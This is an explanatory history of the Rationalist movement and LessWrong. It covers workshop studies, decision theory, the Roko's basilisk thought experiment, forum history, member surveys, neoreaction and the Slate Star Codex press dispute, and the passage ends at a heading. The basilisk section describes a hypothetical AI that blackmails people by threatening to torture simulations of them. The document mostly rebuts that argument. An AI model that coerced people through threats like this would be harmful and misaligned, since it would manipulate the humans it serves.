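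The study also found no improvement in resistance to cognitive bias, even though the workshop was meant to teach rationality. In one question, Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is unmarried. Participants had to say whether a married person was looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Before the workshop 34% got this right, and afterwards 43% did, a difference that could easily be chance. Each person answered the question only once, so the before and after groups were small and the study could have missed a real effect.

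The positive results also have problems. Almost all of them rely on participants' descriptions of themselves. Keys conceded that the workshops teach people that it is desirable to plan for obstacles and to find their emotions helpful, and survey answers on these points contributed to the two largest gains. Nearly a third of the original group never returned the second survey. If none of them changed, the gain of 0.45 would fall to about 0.31.

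The study also had no control group, because CFAR would have had to find people who wanted to attend and turn them away for a year. People may sign up when their lives feel stuck, and would then feel better a year later anyway. Keys replied that people who answered after 15 months had improved no more than people who answered after six. This is good evidence against steady improvement with age, but someone recovering from a bad patch might be back to normal within six months. CFAR's 2012 randomised trial of about 50 people found gains in emotional stability and confidence. Together, the two studies give reason to think that a workshop helps some people feel better and organise themselves better, but they don't show that it makes anyone's beliefs more accurate.

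Members of LessWrong score well on textbook tests of bias. One question on the forum's 2012 survey was whether a large or a small hospital would have more days on which an unusually high share of babies were boys. The small one would, because small samples vary more. In the original study 22% of people got this right, compared with 84% on LessWrong. Among the third of members most involved in the site, 93% answered correctly, against 75% of the least involved third, and differences in intelligence explained little of the gap. However, the most involved members were the most likely to have read about such puzzles.

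### Newcomb's problem and timeless decision theory

Rationalists also argued about what it means to choose rationally. Their favourite test case was a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960. A player faces two boxes, a clear one that holds $1,000 and a sealed one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only the sealed one. A predictor that is nearly always right has already guessed the choice, and put $1,000,000 in the sealed box only if it expected the player to take that box alone.

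| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes the sealed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under causal decision theory, people should consider only what their choice will cause. The money is already in place, and in either column taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, so the player should take both.

Evidential decision theory tells people to choose the act that would be the best news. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, then:

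Sealed box alone: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Both boxes: $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000

Taking the sealed box alone comes out ahead as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

Yudkowsky set out a third answer, timeless decision theory, in 2010. To predict the player so well, the predictor must have worked through the player's reasoning in advance. The same reasoning therefore happens in the predictor's model and in the player's head, and it must reach the same result, just as two calculators must agree on 7 × 8. So a player should choose as if deciding the result wherever the reasoning is carried out. Players who reason this way take only the sealed box and usually become millionaires, though their choice has no effect on the past.

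Timeless and evidential decision theory can recommend different choices if the predictor relies on something other than the player's reasoning. If it looks for a gene that is common among people who take one box, evidential decision theory still recommends taking only the sealed box, because doing so is a sign of having the gene. Timeless decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the gene is not a copy of the player's reasoning and the choice can't alter it.

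Most LessWrong readers sided with Yudkowsky. In the 2013 survey, 1,036 respondents said they would take one box and 119 said they would take both. Among professional philosophers, taking both is the more popular answer. Its defenders reply that the predictor has decided to reward irrational people. Timeless decision theory also has a technical gap. It relies on working out what would follow if a calculation gave a different result, but a calculation can have only one result, and there is no generally accepted way to reason about the others.

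The theory implies that two identical programs can cooperate without communicating. Suppose they are in separate rooms and each must decide whether to help or betray the other. Each would gain by betraying the other whatever the other did, but both would do better if both helped than if both betrayed. Under the theory, both help, because each knows that the other will reach the same decision. In 2010, a LessWrong member called Roko used this kind of reasoning to ask whether a machine that did not yet exist could blackmail people alive today. Ziz LaSota's circle later took it up too.

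### Roko's basilisk

Roko posted his argument on 23 July 2010. It later took the name of the basilisk, a mythical creature that kills anyone who meets its eye. It runs as follows:

1. People will one day build a superintelligence that is otherwise benevolent.
2. It will regard every day of delay as a disaster, because people died whom it could have saved. It will therefore wish that people in the past had worked harder to build it.
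3. It can't reach back in time, but people in the past can try to foresee what it will do. If they expect it to punish everyone who knew about it and failed to help, they have a reason to help.
4. It can punish people who are long dead by creating exact simulations of them and torturing the simulations. Anyone who cares about such a copy as about themselves has reason to be afraid.
5. The threat works only on people who have heard of it, so reading the argument puts the reader in danger.

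Rob Bensinger of MIRI later wrote that Roko had meant this as a reason not to build such an AI.

Most Rationalists who considered the argument thought it failed. Once the machine exists, torturing anyone is a waste of effort, because it can't make the machine arrive any sooner. Roko needed timeless decision theory to get round this, since an AI that uses it might stick to a threat for the sake of the effect that expecting the threat had on people earlier. But the threat has to pay. Let q be the chance that it makes a person help, B the value of that help to the AI, and C the cost of punishing someone who refuses. Threatening is worthwhile only if:

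q × B > (1 − q) × C

If a person never gives in to blackmail, q is zero and the threat would leave the AI worse off, so the AI has no reason to make it.

Yudkowsky added that humans know far too little about a future AI for such a bargain to work. The two programs can cooperate because each knows exactly how the other thinks, but nobody knows how a machine that does not exist would think. People also have no more reason to fear this AI than another that would punish those who helped to build it. Philosophers similarly object that Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God in case he exists, works equally well for rival gods.

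In a 2016 survey of the forum's current and former readers, 72% of those who answered said the argument was wrong. Another 23% thought it was correct but said that, for other reasons, its conclusions did not apply. The remaining 5%, or 75 people, accepted it, although some of them said they didn't know what it was.

### The ban and the distress

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject from LessWrong for five years. He didn't think the argument worked, but Roko had reported that someone was having nightmares about it, and Yudkowsky feared that people might find a version that did work. He treated it as an information hazard, Bostrom's term for the risk that spreading true information will harm people or help someone harm them. Instructions for making a deadly virus are the clearest case. The basilisk fits the definition badly because a false argument isn't true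 information, though it can still frighten people.

The ban was meant to protect readers, but it made the idea famous and let outsiders think that Yudkowsky believed it. In 2014 Slate called the idea "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time".

The basilisk did distress some people. An editor of RationalWiki, a site often critical of LessWrong, said he had received emails from readers who were obsessing over it even though they knew it was silly. They couldn't discuss it on LessWrong, so he started an article about it, and the emails stopped. On this account, the ban had made things worse for the people it was supposed to protect.

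The 2016 survey suggests that lasting fear was rare. About a fifth of respondents had felt anxiety about the basilisk, even for a moment, and more than half of these said they worried about everything. Of 1,518 people, 93 said their longest period of worry had lasted a day or more, and 13 said a month or more. People with anxiety disorders or obsessive-compulsive disorder were much more likely to have been affected. The survey may have missed people who left the movement because of the basilisk, but its results don't suggest widespread panic on the forum.

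Some critics have also suggested that MIRI profits from the fear. People who accepted the argument were about twice as likely as others to donate to MIRI, but the 5% who accepted it gave only about 5% of the money.

### Decline and relaunch

LessWrong was busiest between 2011 and 2013, and then its best writers drifted away. The EA Forum's history says that Yudkowsky turned mainly to fiction around 2013, while Alexander put most of his writing on his new blog, Slate Star Codex. By 2015 activity had fallen to a fraction of its peak. LessWrong's own account also attributes the decline to the movement's success offline. MIRI had enough supporters for Yudkowsky to return to research, CFAR was developing its techniques mostly in person, and people were spending more time on the Bay Area community. Some writers also wanted to write without having to consider whether a subject belonged on LessWrong.

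Many readers followed the writers to other sites. In the 2016 survey, 64% of respondents regularly read Scott Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex, and only 13% regularly read LessWrong. The survey was aimed at people who had moved to other sites, so it probably understates LessWrong's remaining audience, but Alexander's blog had become the movement's main meeting place.

In 2017 a team led by Oliver Habryka took over the forum. According to *A Brief History of LessWrong*, volunteers had run it until then, and some people had declared it dead. Habryka's team rebuilt it on new software as LessWrong 2.0, and it had full-time developers for the first time. The relaunch late that year coincided with the release of Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria*, and activity recovered. In 2018 the team added the AI Alignment Forum, a companion site for technical research.

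LessWrong has since recovered, with about 22 million page views in 2025, or 60,000 a day, compared with a little over 15,000 a day at its earlier peak. Much of the new interest is in AI. Chatbots now send many visitors to the site, and some people use chatbots to write posts, which the moderators have to find and reject.

### Lightcone and Lighthaven

According to the EA Forum, the team behind the forum became Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021 and took on other projects for the movement. It was legally part of CFAR until Habryka set up a separate charity, as he described in *Lightcone Infrastructure*, a funding appeal on Manifund. Lightcone also built the website for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the arrival of superintelligence.

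Its most visible project is Lighthaven, a campus in a former Berkeley hotel, the Rose Garden Inn. Lightcone completed the purchase in November 2022, partly with money from the foundation of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed a week later. FTX's bankruptcy administrators then tried to recover about $5 million in grants. In September 2023 Habryka announced in *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings* that the seven renovated buildings were available for roughly $100 to $250 per person per day, with better terms for projects that Lightcone thought good for the world.

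Lighthaven now hosts conferences, training programmes and resident researchers. In 2025, more than 600 people came to LessOnline, an annual festival for bloggers. That November, 41 writers paid to stay for a month and publish a post every day, and they produced almost 30% of everything that appeared on LessWrong. Thornton (2026), a less impressed visitor, describes in *Public hands* soft-handed people enjoying craft drinks and "the world they have created for themselves".

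Lightcone has critics inside the movement too. In a November 2025 post, *Reasons against donating to Lightcone Infrastructure*, Mikhail made several complaints about the organisation and Habryka, including one about Lighthaven's use as a conference venue. Habryka replied that many of the claims were false and that he had pointed out errors in a draft.

Lighthaven nearly covered its costs in 2025, earning about $3.2 million against costs of $3.6 million, including $1 million in mortgage interest. LessWrong earns very little and depends on donations. In December 2025 Habryka said that Lightcone needed about $2 million for the coming year, and that if it raised less than $1.4 million he expected to close it and sell the campus. Lightcone Infrastructure's donation page, *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, shows a total of $1,457,155, though this may not include every gift.

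## The Gray Tribe and the surveys: who the members are, 2009–2026

Most people who read the movement's blogs have never visited Lighthaven or lived in a Berkeley group house. In surveys of these readers, many respondents are programmers, but only a quarter to a third call themselves libertarians. Liberals and social democrats together outnumber the libertarians by about two to one. Outsiders nevertheless often picture the readers as libertarian programmers, and some call them the Gray Tribe, a name that Alexander coined in 2014.

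### Red, Blue and Gray

Alexander introduced the name in *I Can Tolerate Anything Except The Outgroup*, an essay he published on Slate Star Codex in September 2014. He argued that tolerance is a virtue only when it is difficult. Someone who has nothing against gay people doesn't need tolerance to be kind to them. The test is how that person treats their outgroup, the people they dislike.

Alexander thought that people's outgroups are usually near rivals rather than distant enemies. He summarized this as "proximity plus small differences" and repeated the argument in *Post-Partisanship Is Hyper-Partisanship* (2016). His example was Nazi Germany. German Jews looked like other Germans, spoke the same language and came from a similar culture, and some didn't know they had Jewish ancestry until they checked a grandparent's birth certificate. The Nazis murdered the Jews but got on well with Japan,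 even though the Japanese had almost nothing in common with the Germans.

This example is better evidence for proximity than for similarity. Neighbours compete for jobs, land and power, so they have reasons to quarrel whether or not they are alike. Alexander also gave the example of his friends, who said after American forces killed Osama bin Laden in 2011 that it was wrong to celebrate anyone's death. Some of the same friends celebrated when Margaret Thatcher died in 2013. He concluded that bin Laden was too remote for them to hate, whereas Thatcher resembled the conservatives they argued with at home.

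He called those conservatives the Red Tribe. Its typical members are evangelical Christians who own guns, watch American football and listen to country music. The Blue Tribe is liberal, vaguely agnostic and highly educated, and its members marry late and drive Priuses. Alexander meant these as cultures rather than parties, so a person can belong to one tribe and vote with the other.

He was struck by how little the two mix. Polls found that 46% of Americans were creationists, but he couldn't think of one among the 150 or so people he knew. If half of Americans are creationists and he had met people at random, the chance of this would have been:

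(1/2)^150 ≈ 1/10^45

He had never tried to avoid creationists. He had simply lived and worked among Blues.

Alexander introduced the third tribe in a parenthesis, spelling it "Grey" and calling it partly formed. He described its members as libertarians and Dawkins-style atheists who read a lot of blogs, eat a paleo diet, drink the meal replacement Soylent, call football "sportsball" and get angry about the War on Drugs and government surveillance.

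In the same parenthesis he conceded the main objection, that Grays are a faction of Blue, saying they could count as Blues most of the time. The two groups share an education, a lack of religion and a relaxed attitude to gay people, and some of his readers still think Grays are just Blues with a few complaints about the left. Alexander's best reason for separating them came at the end of the essay, when he noticed that he had enjoyed criticising the Blue Tribe. Since people don't enjoy criticising their own side, he suspected that the Blues were his outgroup, though by his own theory that would also make them the people he most resembled.

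The Gray Tribe is wider than the Rationalist movement, since a person can have all its traits without having heard of LessWrong. A programmer in Texas who votes Libertarian, reads economics blogs and thinks the fear of AI is silly is Gray but not a Rationalist. A Rationalist can also be hardly Gray, for example a socialist who has read all the Sequences and runs a LessWrong meetup. Some people in the technology industry have since used "Gray" as the name of a political faction.

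In *The Ideology Is Not The Movement*, Alexander described the Rationalists as a tribe of people who were already alike before they met. He added that a tribe with too little culture of its own dissolves into the surrounding population. His account drew partly on the Robbers Cave experiment, in which researchers brought 22 similar boys to a summer camp in two groups. The groups traded insults at their first meeting, and later one burned the other's flag. The researchers' earlier attempt failed because the boys had made friends before being separated, so dividing people does not always make them enemies.

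If Alexander is right about the Rationalists, they should have a lot in common besides LessWrong. Surveys can show whether they do, but not whether they were alike before they joined.

### What the surveys found

Alexander ran the first LessWrong survey in 2009, and 166 people answered. The number of respondents reached 3,083 in 2016, fell to 61 in 2020, recovered to 558 in 2023, and fell again to 279 in 2024. A volunteer who goes by Screwtape has run the recent surveys, including one that closed in January 2026. LessWrong's *Surveys* index listed no results for that one by June 2026, so the 2024 figures are the newest.

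Alexander surveys the readers of his blog separately. He received 649 responses in 2014 and 8,171 in 2019. *ACX Survey Results 2024* reports 5,981, and *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) reports 5,975.

The table shows the results from LessWrong.

| | 2011 (1,090 people) unless stated | 2023 (558 people) | 2024 (279 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median age | 25 | 29 | 31 |
| Gender | 89% male, 8% female | 75% cisgender men, 10% cisgender women, 6% trans women, 5% non-binary | 81% cisgender men, 7% cisgender women, 5% trans women, 4% non-binary |
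| Ethnicity | 86% white | 79% non-Hispanic white, 9% Asian, 1% Black | 78% non-Hispanic white, 8% Asian, 1% Black |
| Education | 60% with a bachelor's degree or higher | 70% | 70% |
| Occupation | Over a third in computing or AI | 56% in computing, including 16% in AI | 58% in computing, including 15% in AI |
| Country | – | 50% US, 7% Canada, 7% Germany, 6% UK | 49% US, 7% UK, 7% Canada, 6% Germany |
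| Religion | – | 78% atheist, 14% agnostic, 6% theist | 78% atheist, 11% agnostic, 9% theist |
| Politics | 34% liberal, 32% libertarian, 27% socialist, 3% conservative | 32% liberal, 25% libertarian, 22% social democrat, 2% conservative | 36% liberal, 28% libertarian, 18% social democrat, 5% conservative |
| Diagnoses | 2016 (3,083 people): 25% depression, 14% ADHD, 8% autism | – | – |

Respondents have aged, but by less than a year per year, so new people are still arriving. The share who were students fell from 43% in 2011 to 19% in 2024. Respondents are still much younger than American adults, whose median age was 49 in the data used in Screwtape's *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* (November 2025). In the same data, about 18% of American adults are Black, compared with roughly 1% of LessWrong respondents, though half of those respondents live outside the United States.

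Respondents also earn less than the stereotype of a Silicon Valley programmer suggests. Their median income was $65,000 in 2024, and a quarter of them earned $20,000 or less. A few very high earners raised the mean to about $128,000.

Alexander described the Grays as atheists, and nearly four in five respondents are. However, 63% of the 2024 sample grew up in families that believed in God.

In the 2016 LessWrong survey, 8% of respondents said they had been diagnosed with autism, and a further 13% said they had it but had no formal diagnosis. The survey compared the 8% with a background rate of about 1.5%, which makes the diagnosis look more than five times as common on LessWrong as elsewhere. Boys are diagnosed several times as often as girls, so any mostly male group would be above average, but the gap is too large for the sex ratio to explain fully.

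The answers fit Alexander's social definition of the movement less well. He had described Rationalists as people who befriend, employ and date one another, but most respondents apparently know the movement mainly through reading. In 2024, 65% of respondents had never been to a LessWrong meetup, only 13% had definitely found a job or an employee through the community, and 9% had dated someone they met there.

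### What they expect from AI

LessWrong's surveys have long included a question about when the Singularity will happen. In 2011 the median answer was 2080, and the 75th percentile was 2150 in each of the five surveys from 2011 to 2016. After a six-year gap in the data, the answers were much earlier. The 2022 median was earlier than the 25th percentile in 2016, and the median was 2040 in both 2023 and 2024. The obvious explanation is that language models improved enormously during the gap, though the people answering had also changed.

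The answers still vary widely. In 2024 the middle half of respondents gave dates for the Singularity between 2032 and 2060. Respondents may mean different things by "Singularity", since a narrower question in 2023, about when AI would be able to do the intellectual work of human experts, produced earlier dates, with a median of 2030.

Comparing their fears over time is harder. In the 2011 LessWrong survey, about 18% of respondents chose an engineered pandemic as the catastrophe most likely to wipe out most of humanity, and 17% chose AI. Later surveys instead recorded respondents' estimates of the probability that a catastrophe of any kind would kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100. The median estimate seems to have dropped from 65% in 2023 to 30% in 2024.

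The wording probably explains the drop. The 2023 question was about the chance of humanity reaching 2100 *without* such a catastrophe, although its heading suggested the opposite. An answer of 65% therefore meant a 35% chance of catastrophe, close to the 30% that respondents gave after Screwtape fixed the question, so opinion may hardly have changed.

Screwtape ran into a similar problem when comparing Astral Codex Ten readers with the American public. The readers appeared less worried about AI, which would be surprising if true. But the national survey was about AI taking people's jobs, whereas Alexander's question was about existential risk.

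Many LessWrong readers have a professional interest in the subject. In 2024, 24% said they belonged to the AI alignment community, and another 29% said they "sorta" did. Readers mostly approved of AI's growing share of the forum. Asked in 2023 whether the site's filling up with alignment posts had been good for the world, they gave an average answer of 6.7 out of 10. But "AI content" was a common answer to both what was best about the site and what was worst.

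### The overlap with effective altruism

In 2023, 28% of respondents said they were also effective altruists, 35% said "sorta" and 37% said no. In 2024, 26% said yes and 43% said no. Among Astral Codex Ten readers in 2025, 12% said yes and 55% said no.

The EA Survey, which a different team runs, finds a similar population. Most respondents are white men, their average age is rising and many attended leading universities. They lean further left than LessWrong readers. In 2019, 72% placed themselves on the left or centre left, and just over 3% on the right or centre right. The EA Survey uses a left-to-right scale rather than LessWrong's list of labels, so a libertarian might answer the two surveys differently.

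Effective altruists disagree about how much AI matters. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reported that effective altruists generally considered AI risk a less promising cause than global health or animal welfare. A reply drew on much larger samples, in which global poverty was only slightly ahead of AI risk, and animal welfare was well behind both. It added that the most engaged members favour causes concerned with the long-term future. A survey that reaches many casual supporters will therefore make the movement look less worried about AI than one that reaches mainly its staff and organisers.

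### How many Rationalists there are

Nobody keeps a list of members, and counts of readers are a poor substitute. In *2011 Survey Results*, Alexander warned that 1,090 responses did not mean 1,090 people posting on LessWrong. He could be sure of only 519, because the other respondents had no karma or had skipped the question.

The two sets of surveys allow a rough estimate, using a method that ecologists use to count fish. They catch and tag some fish, then see what share of a second catch has tags. *2022 Survey Results* shows that 88 of the 184 people who answered the question, or 48%, had also taken that year's Astral Codex Ten survey. If those 184 people were typical Rationalists, Alexander's surveys reach about 48% of the movement. In his 2025 survey, 700 readers said they identified as a "Less Wronger" or rationalist, and another 2,396 said "sorta". So:

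Those who said yes: 700 / 0.48 ≈ 1,500

Including those who said "sorta": 3,096 / 0.48 ≈ 6,500

Both figures are probably too low. People who like filling in surveys are likely to take both surveys, so Alexander probably reaches less than 48% of everyone else. The calculation also combines surveys taken about three years apart. Still, it suggests the movement has thousands of members rather than hundreds of thousands, and a much larger readership.

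Far fewer people take part in person than the thousands who read Alexander's blog. In his 2025 survey, 244 respondents regularly went to the blog's meetups. In the 2023 LessWrong survey, 27 respondents had spent years in the Californian community, where most of the movement's institutions are. Many residents presumably didn't take the survey.

### Who answers, and how truthfully

Everyone in these surveys volunteered, and the most committed readers are the most likely to volunteer. Of the 2024 respondents, more than half had taken an earlier survey, and 41% had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, which run to thousands of pages. About 27% had written a post that the moderators chose for the front page. Screwtape didn't believe that 27% of all LessWrong users had done so, and attributed the figure to the kind of person who takes the survey.

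Publicity also affects who responds. In 2023, Screwtape asked podcasts and chat groups to advertise the survey at different times and counted the responses that followed each announcement. About 17% of respondents arrived through Discord, so the members of one busy chat group can noticeably change the results of a survey with 558 responses.

Changes in turnout can also look like changes of opinion. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of EA Survey respondents on the centre left rose, even though their number fell by about 300. The total number of respondents fell by about 40%, with a proportionally larger drop elsewhere on the political scale. The higher share is therefore not evidence that the movement recruited moderates.

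The intelligence figures are the least reliable. The mean IQ reported in 2024 was 137, a score that fewer than one person in a hundred reaches. Only 66 of the 279 respondents gave a number, and people with disappointing scores have less reason to share them. A quarter of those who gave their age at testing had taken the test before they were twelve, and children's tests can produce very high scores that the same people would not get on adult tests. The 73 people who reported results on the current SAT, the American university entrance exam, averaged 1,493 out of 1,600, so the group is probably well above average in intelligence, though its mean IQ may be some way below 137.

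A few respondents give joke answers. In the 2023 survey, Screwtape asked whether Barack Obama is secretly a hippopotamus, and two respondents were practically certain that he is. Everyone who answered the final question said they had completed the survey honestly.

Organisers have also changed the political questions. The original choices were liberal, libertarian, conservative, socialist and communist. The survey gave Scandinavia as its example of socialism, so many of the 27% who chose "socialist" in 2011 probably wanted high taxes and a generous welfare state rather than public ownership of industry. In 2014 "social democrat" replaced "socialist". In 2022 a mistake let people write in any label, which drew responses away from the standard ones. *2024 Unofficial LW Community Census, Request for Comments* (2024) describes cutting the survey from about 150 questions to under 100 and removing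 all but one of the detailed questions on politics. *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census, Request for Comments* (2025) planned seven questions on politics and fifteen on probability.

The main political label is therefore the best record of how members' politics have changed, but it is too crude to show small shifts. The share of conservatives rose from 2% to 5% between 2023 and 2024, an increase from 10 people to 13.

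### Whether most members are libertarian or right-wing

Libertarians are the second-largest group in all three surveys in the table. They are a minority, but their share is far higher than in the general public, and some of their attitudes are common among people who use other labels. In 2024, 61% of respondents wanted power to be more dispersed and only 8% wanted it more centralised. In 2023, respondents mostly disagreed that the government knows how to balance costs and benefits, with an average answer of 2 on a scale of 1 to 5.

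It is possible to work out how biased the sample would have to be for libertarians to be the real majority. Let s be their share of the respondents, and suppose that other members are k times as likely as libertarians to take the survey. Each libertarian who answers then stands for k times as many members as anyone else does, and the true share of libertarians is:

k × s / (k × s + 1 − s)

This equals one half when k = (1 − s) / s. In 2024, s was 0.275, so k would have to be about 2.6, meaning that other members would need to be more than two and a half times as likely to respond. The 2011 survey had almost four times as many respondents and a similar result, so a bias that large would have to have lasted over a decade.

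The case for calling most members right-wing is weaker still. Of the 258 people who gave a label in 2024, 17 (7%) were conservatives, reactionaries or, in one case, a "Social Darwinist". For the right to be a hidden majority, everyone else would have to be 14 times as likely as right-wing members to respond. Counting every libertarian as right-wing raises the share to 34%, and everyone else would then need to be only about twice as likely to respond. A bias of that size is possible in a volunteer survey, but this count includes people who want drugs legalised and the state kept out of their sex lives, and many of them would object to being called right-wing.

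Alexander's much larger surveys had similar results. In 2025, 7.4% of his respondents had a favourable view of Donald Trump, up from 4.3% the year before. They were also lenient on crime. For a first shoplifting offence, 86% wanted no jail time, and 66% wanted a month or less even for someone caught ten times. This surprised Alexander, because the comments under his posts on crime are full of demands for harsher punishment and are a poor guide to his readers' politics.

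The surveys also partly support the objection that the Gray Tribe is a faction of Blue. In 2024 Screwtape asked which political identity respondents found hardest to empathise with. Communists came first with 22%, almost level with reactionaries, and social Darwinists were third with 17%. Conservatives got 10%, and liberals, the group Alexander had suspected was his outgroup, got 3%. These are roughly the answers one would expect from ordinary liberals, although the question had no option for the social justice activists whom Grays most often complain about. Readers were divided in 2023 on whether "woke culture" had taken over academia and suppressed dissent, with an average answer of 3.2 out of 5, close to neutral.

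Only three people called themselves reactionaries in 2024. Others may not have said so, since even in an anonymous survey people can be reluctant to admit to views that would cost them friends or a job. A few dozen readers with far-right views would barely change these percentages, but they could write a large share of the comments.

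## Neoreaction, race and the technology right, 2010–2026

Critics have argued for more than a decade that the Rationalist movement leads people to the far right, although only three people called themselves reactionaries in LessWrong's 2024 survey. Rationalists and neoreactionaries did have contact. Curtis Yarvin, who founded neoreaction, drew some of his early readers from the comments of Overcoming Bias. Scott Alexander wrote a widely read summary of neoreactionary ideas in 2013, and in a private email the next year he defended some neoreactionary claims about race. The ideas certainly circulated among Rationalists, but it is much harder to find out whether they converted anyone.

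### Yarvin's ideas and his early readers

Yarvin, a programmer, started the blog Unqualified Reservations in 2007 under the name Mencius Moldbug. The magazine Commonweal traces his politics to the libertarian economists Murray Rothbard and Ludwig von Mises, then to Hans-Hermann Hoppe, a libertarian critic of democracy, and above all to Thomas Carlyle, the Victorian admirer of strong rulers. None of these writers is connected to Rationalism, and Yarvin began blogging before LessWrong existed.

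Curtis Yarvin's case against democracy starts from the desire for power. He thinks democracy is popular because it gives everyone a useless fragment of power, according to emptywheel's *Introduction To Series On Curtis Yarvin*, which summarises work by the scholar Joshua Tait. In his view, people keep wanting more, so society divides power further and order breaks down.

Yarvin proposed running the state as a company instead. Shareholders would own the country, and their board would appoint a chief executive with absolute authority and dismiss him if profits fell. The board would also hold cryptographic keys that could disable the army's weapons, so that a dismissed ruler couldn't fight back. Residents would have no vote, but they could move to a rival city-state. Some LessWrong readers pointed out that a ruler who allows his subjects no other remedy has little reason to let them leave.

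Yarvin commented on Overcoming Bias in its early years and later debated Robin Hanson in person. When a LessWrong member asked why Moldbug was so popular on the forum, Yudkowsky added a note to the question saying that he wasn't. In the 2012 survey, 30 of 1,195 respondents (2.5%) had called themselves reactionary or "Moldbuggian". Yudkowsky thought that if this share was higher than in the general population, the readers Yarvin had brought to Overcoming Bias were enough to explain it. A figure this small may also include some joke answers. Alexander thinks roughly 4% of poll answers are insincere, and he calls this "Lizardman's constant".

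One neoreactionary, Michael Anissimov, had been closer to the centre of the movement, as media director of the Singularity Institute. He wrote for More Right, a blog whose name played on LessWrong's. Yudkowsky publicly disowned the blog.

### Alexander's summary and his rebuttal

In March 2013 Alexander published *Reactionary Philosophy in an Enormous, Planet-Sized Nutshell*. He tried to make the best possible case for a view he didn't hold, which Rationalists call steelmanning. In a passage that the blog Isegoria reproduced, he described Western society as moving left for centuries, from the divine right of kings to social democracy, and as praising critics as bold only when they tell it to do more of what it is already doing. The blogger thought Alexander had passed the "ideological Turing test" by describing a position so well that its supporters would take him for one of them.

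This was useful both to people who wanted to understand neoreaction and to neoreactionaries. Even sympathetic readers complained that Yarvin took thousands of words to reach his point. Alexander had introduced his ideas clearly, and to a much larger audience.

Seven months later, Alexander wrote a rebuttal, *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ*, dated 20 October 2013. He defined neoreaction as support for a return to traditional government and society, especially monarchy and an "ethno-nationalist state". He worried that he had made its arguments look better than they were, and this time he attacked the claims neoreactionaries actually made.

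Anissimov had argued that modern society was in severe decline. Alexander replied that if progressive politics had been ruining the West since the French Revolution, the damage should appear as a long trend in many countries. He then checked Anissimov's examples one at a time:

- The American suicide rate fell by about 20% between 1960 and 2002, and Britain's had peaked in 1905.
- Happiness had risen since 1946 in 19 of the 26 countries with long records.
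- Anissimov's chart of rising government debt ignored both inflation and economic growth.
- A study he cited to show that people were becoming more impatient compared different countries, not different periods.

Alexander was less convincing on crime. Yarvin liked to quote a Victorian writer who said that a man could walk anywhere in England without fear. Alexander answered that the Victorian murder rate was between one and two per 100,000 people, compared with 1.2 in modern Britain. But in his own source, the rate was rarely more than one by the end of the 1880s, and lower still after 1900. The late Victorians therefore had a slightly lower recorded murder rate than modern Britain, unless the many unrecorded infanticides make up the difference. Alexander showed more convincingly that Victorians didn't feel safe. London had panics about street robbers in 1856 and 1862, and *Punch* ran cartoons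 of men fleeing from their own shadows.

Neoreactionaries said Alexander had picked the wrong target. Isegoria quoted the blogger Foseti, who had never seen a reactionary argue that everything was getting worse. Foseti complained instead that nothing outside a few technical fields was getting better. In March 2014 Alexander added a note conceding that he had unfairly treated all reactionaries as followers of Anissimov, and that the section on decline was weaker than it should be. He still thought many of his conclusions were correct.

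### The culture-war thread

Readers of Slate Star Codex also had a forum on Reddit, where the moderators confined arguments about race, gender and immigration to a weekly "culture war" thread. Any view was welcome if its author was polite. The thread became one of the busiest parts of the forum, and outsiders judged Alexander by its worst comments. In February 2019 he announced that he had asked the moderators to end the thread, because people who held him responsible for it were harassing him.

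The regulars moved to a new forum called The Motte, which left Reddit for its own website in 2022. The name comes from a type of castle whose defenders could retreat from an open courtyard, the bailey, to a fortified mound, the motte. Philosophers use this retreat as a metaphor for making a bold claim and, when challenged, pretending to have made only a modest one.

Critics cite the thread as a place where liberals became reactionaries. Some may have done, but a forum can move right without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 70 of its 100 regulars lean left and 30 lean right, that nobody new joins, and that 5% of the left-wing regulars leave each month, tired of arguing about whether some races are stupider than others, while only 2% of the others do. After three years:

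Left: 70 × 0.95^36 ≈ 11

Right: 30 × 0.98^36 ≈ 14.5

The right then has a clear majority, although no one has converted. These rates are invented, but people who feel insulted do tend to leave. Showing that people had converted would require following the same people over time.

### The New Yorker, The New York Times and a name

The charge reached a much wider public after Cade Metz, a technology reporter at The New York Times, began work on an article about Slate Star Codex in 2020. Alexander, who wrote under his first and middle names, says Metz told him the article would be about the blog's early warnings on the coronavirus, and that the newspaper would print his surname. He objected that patients shouldn't be able to read their psychiatrist's daily thoughts, and that strangers sometimes stalk internet writers. That June he deleted the blog in protest.

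According to Alexander's *Statement on New York Times Article*, 513,000 people read the post that he left in place of his blog. Thousands signed a petition on his behalf. The New Yorker published an article about the affair in July, before the New York Times did. In it, Gideon Lewis-Kraus presented the affair as part of a wider war between Silicon Valley and the press. The economist David Friedman, in *New Yorker Article on the Slate Star Codex Controversy*, found the article perceptive and reasonably fair. He noted that it mostly criticised the overreaction of Alexander's supporters and didn't print Alexander's surname. De Marco (2020) reported in *Scooped* that readers of the blog liked it too.

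Alexander left his job and started blogging again in January 2021 under his full name, Scott Siskind. The Times published Metz's article, *Silicon Valley's Safe Space*, three weeks later.

Neither side had an overwhelming case about publishing Alexander's real name. Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says* was hostile to the newspaper, but even it said that anyone could already find the name through Google. Metz gave the same defence in a March 2024 interview with a LessWrong member, *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*, saying that Alexander had chosen to become an influential blogger and that finding his name took less than five minutes. But the Times had let a socialist podcaster keep his pseudonym, Virgil Texas, so it didn't always insist on real names. In the comments under the interview, one LessWrong member pointed out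 that the disasters Alexander feared had never happened, and others replied that he had prevented them by giving up his job first.

### What the article alleged

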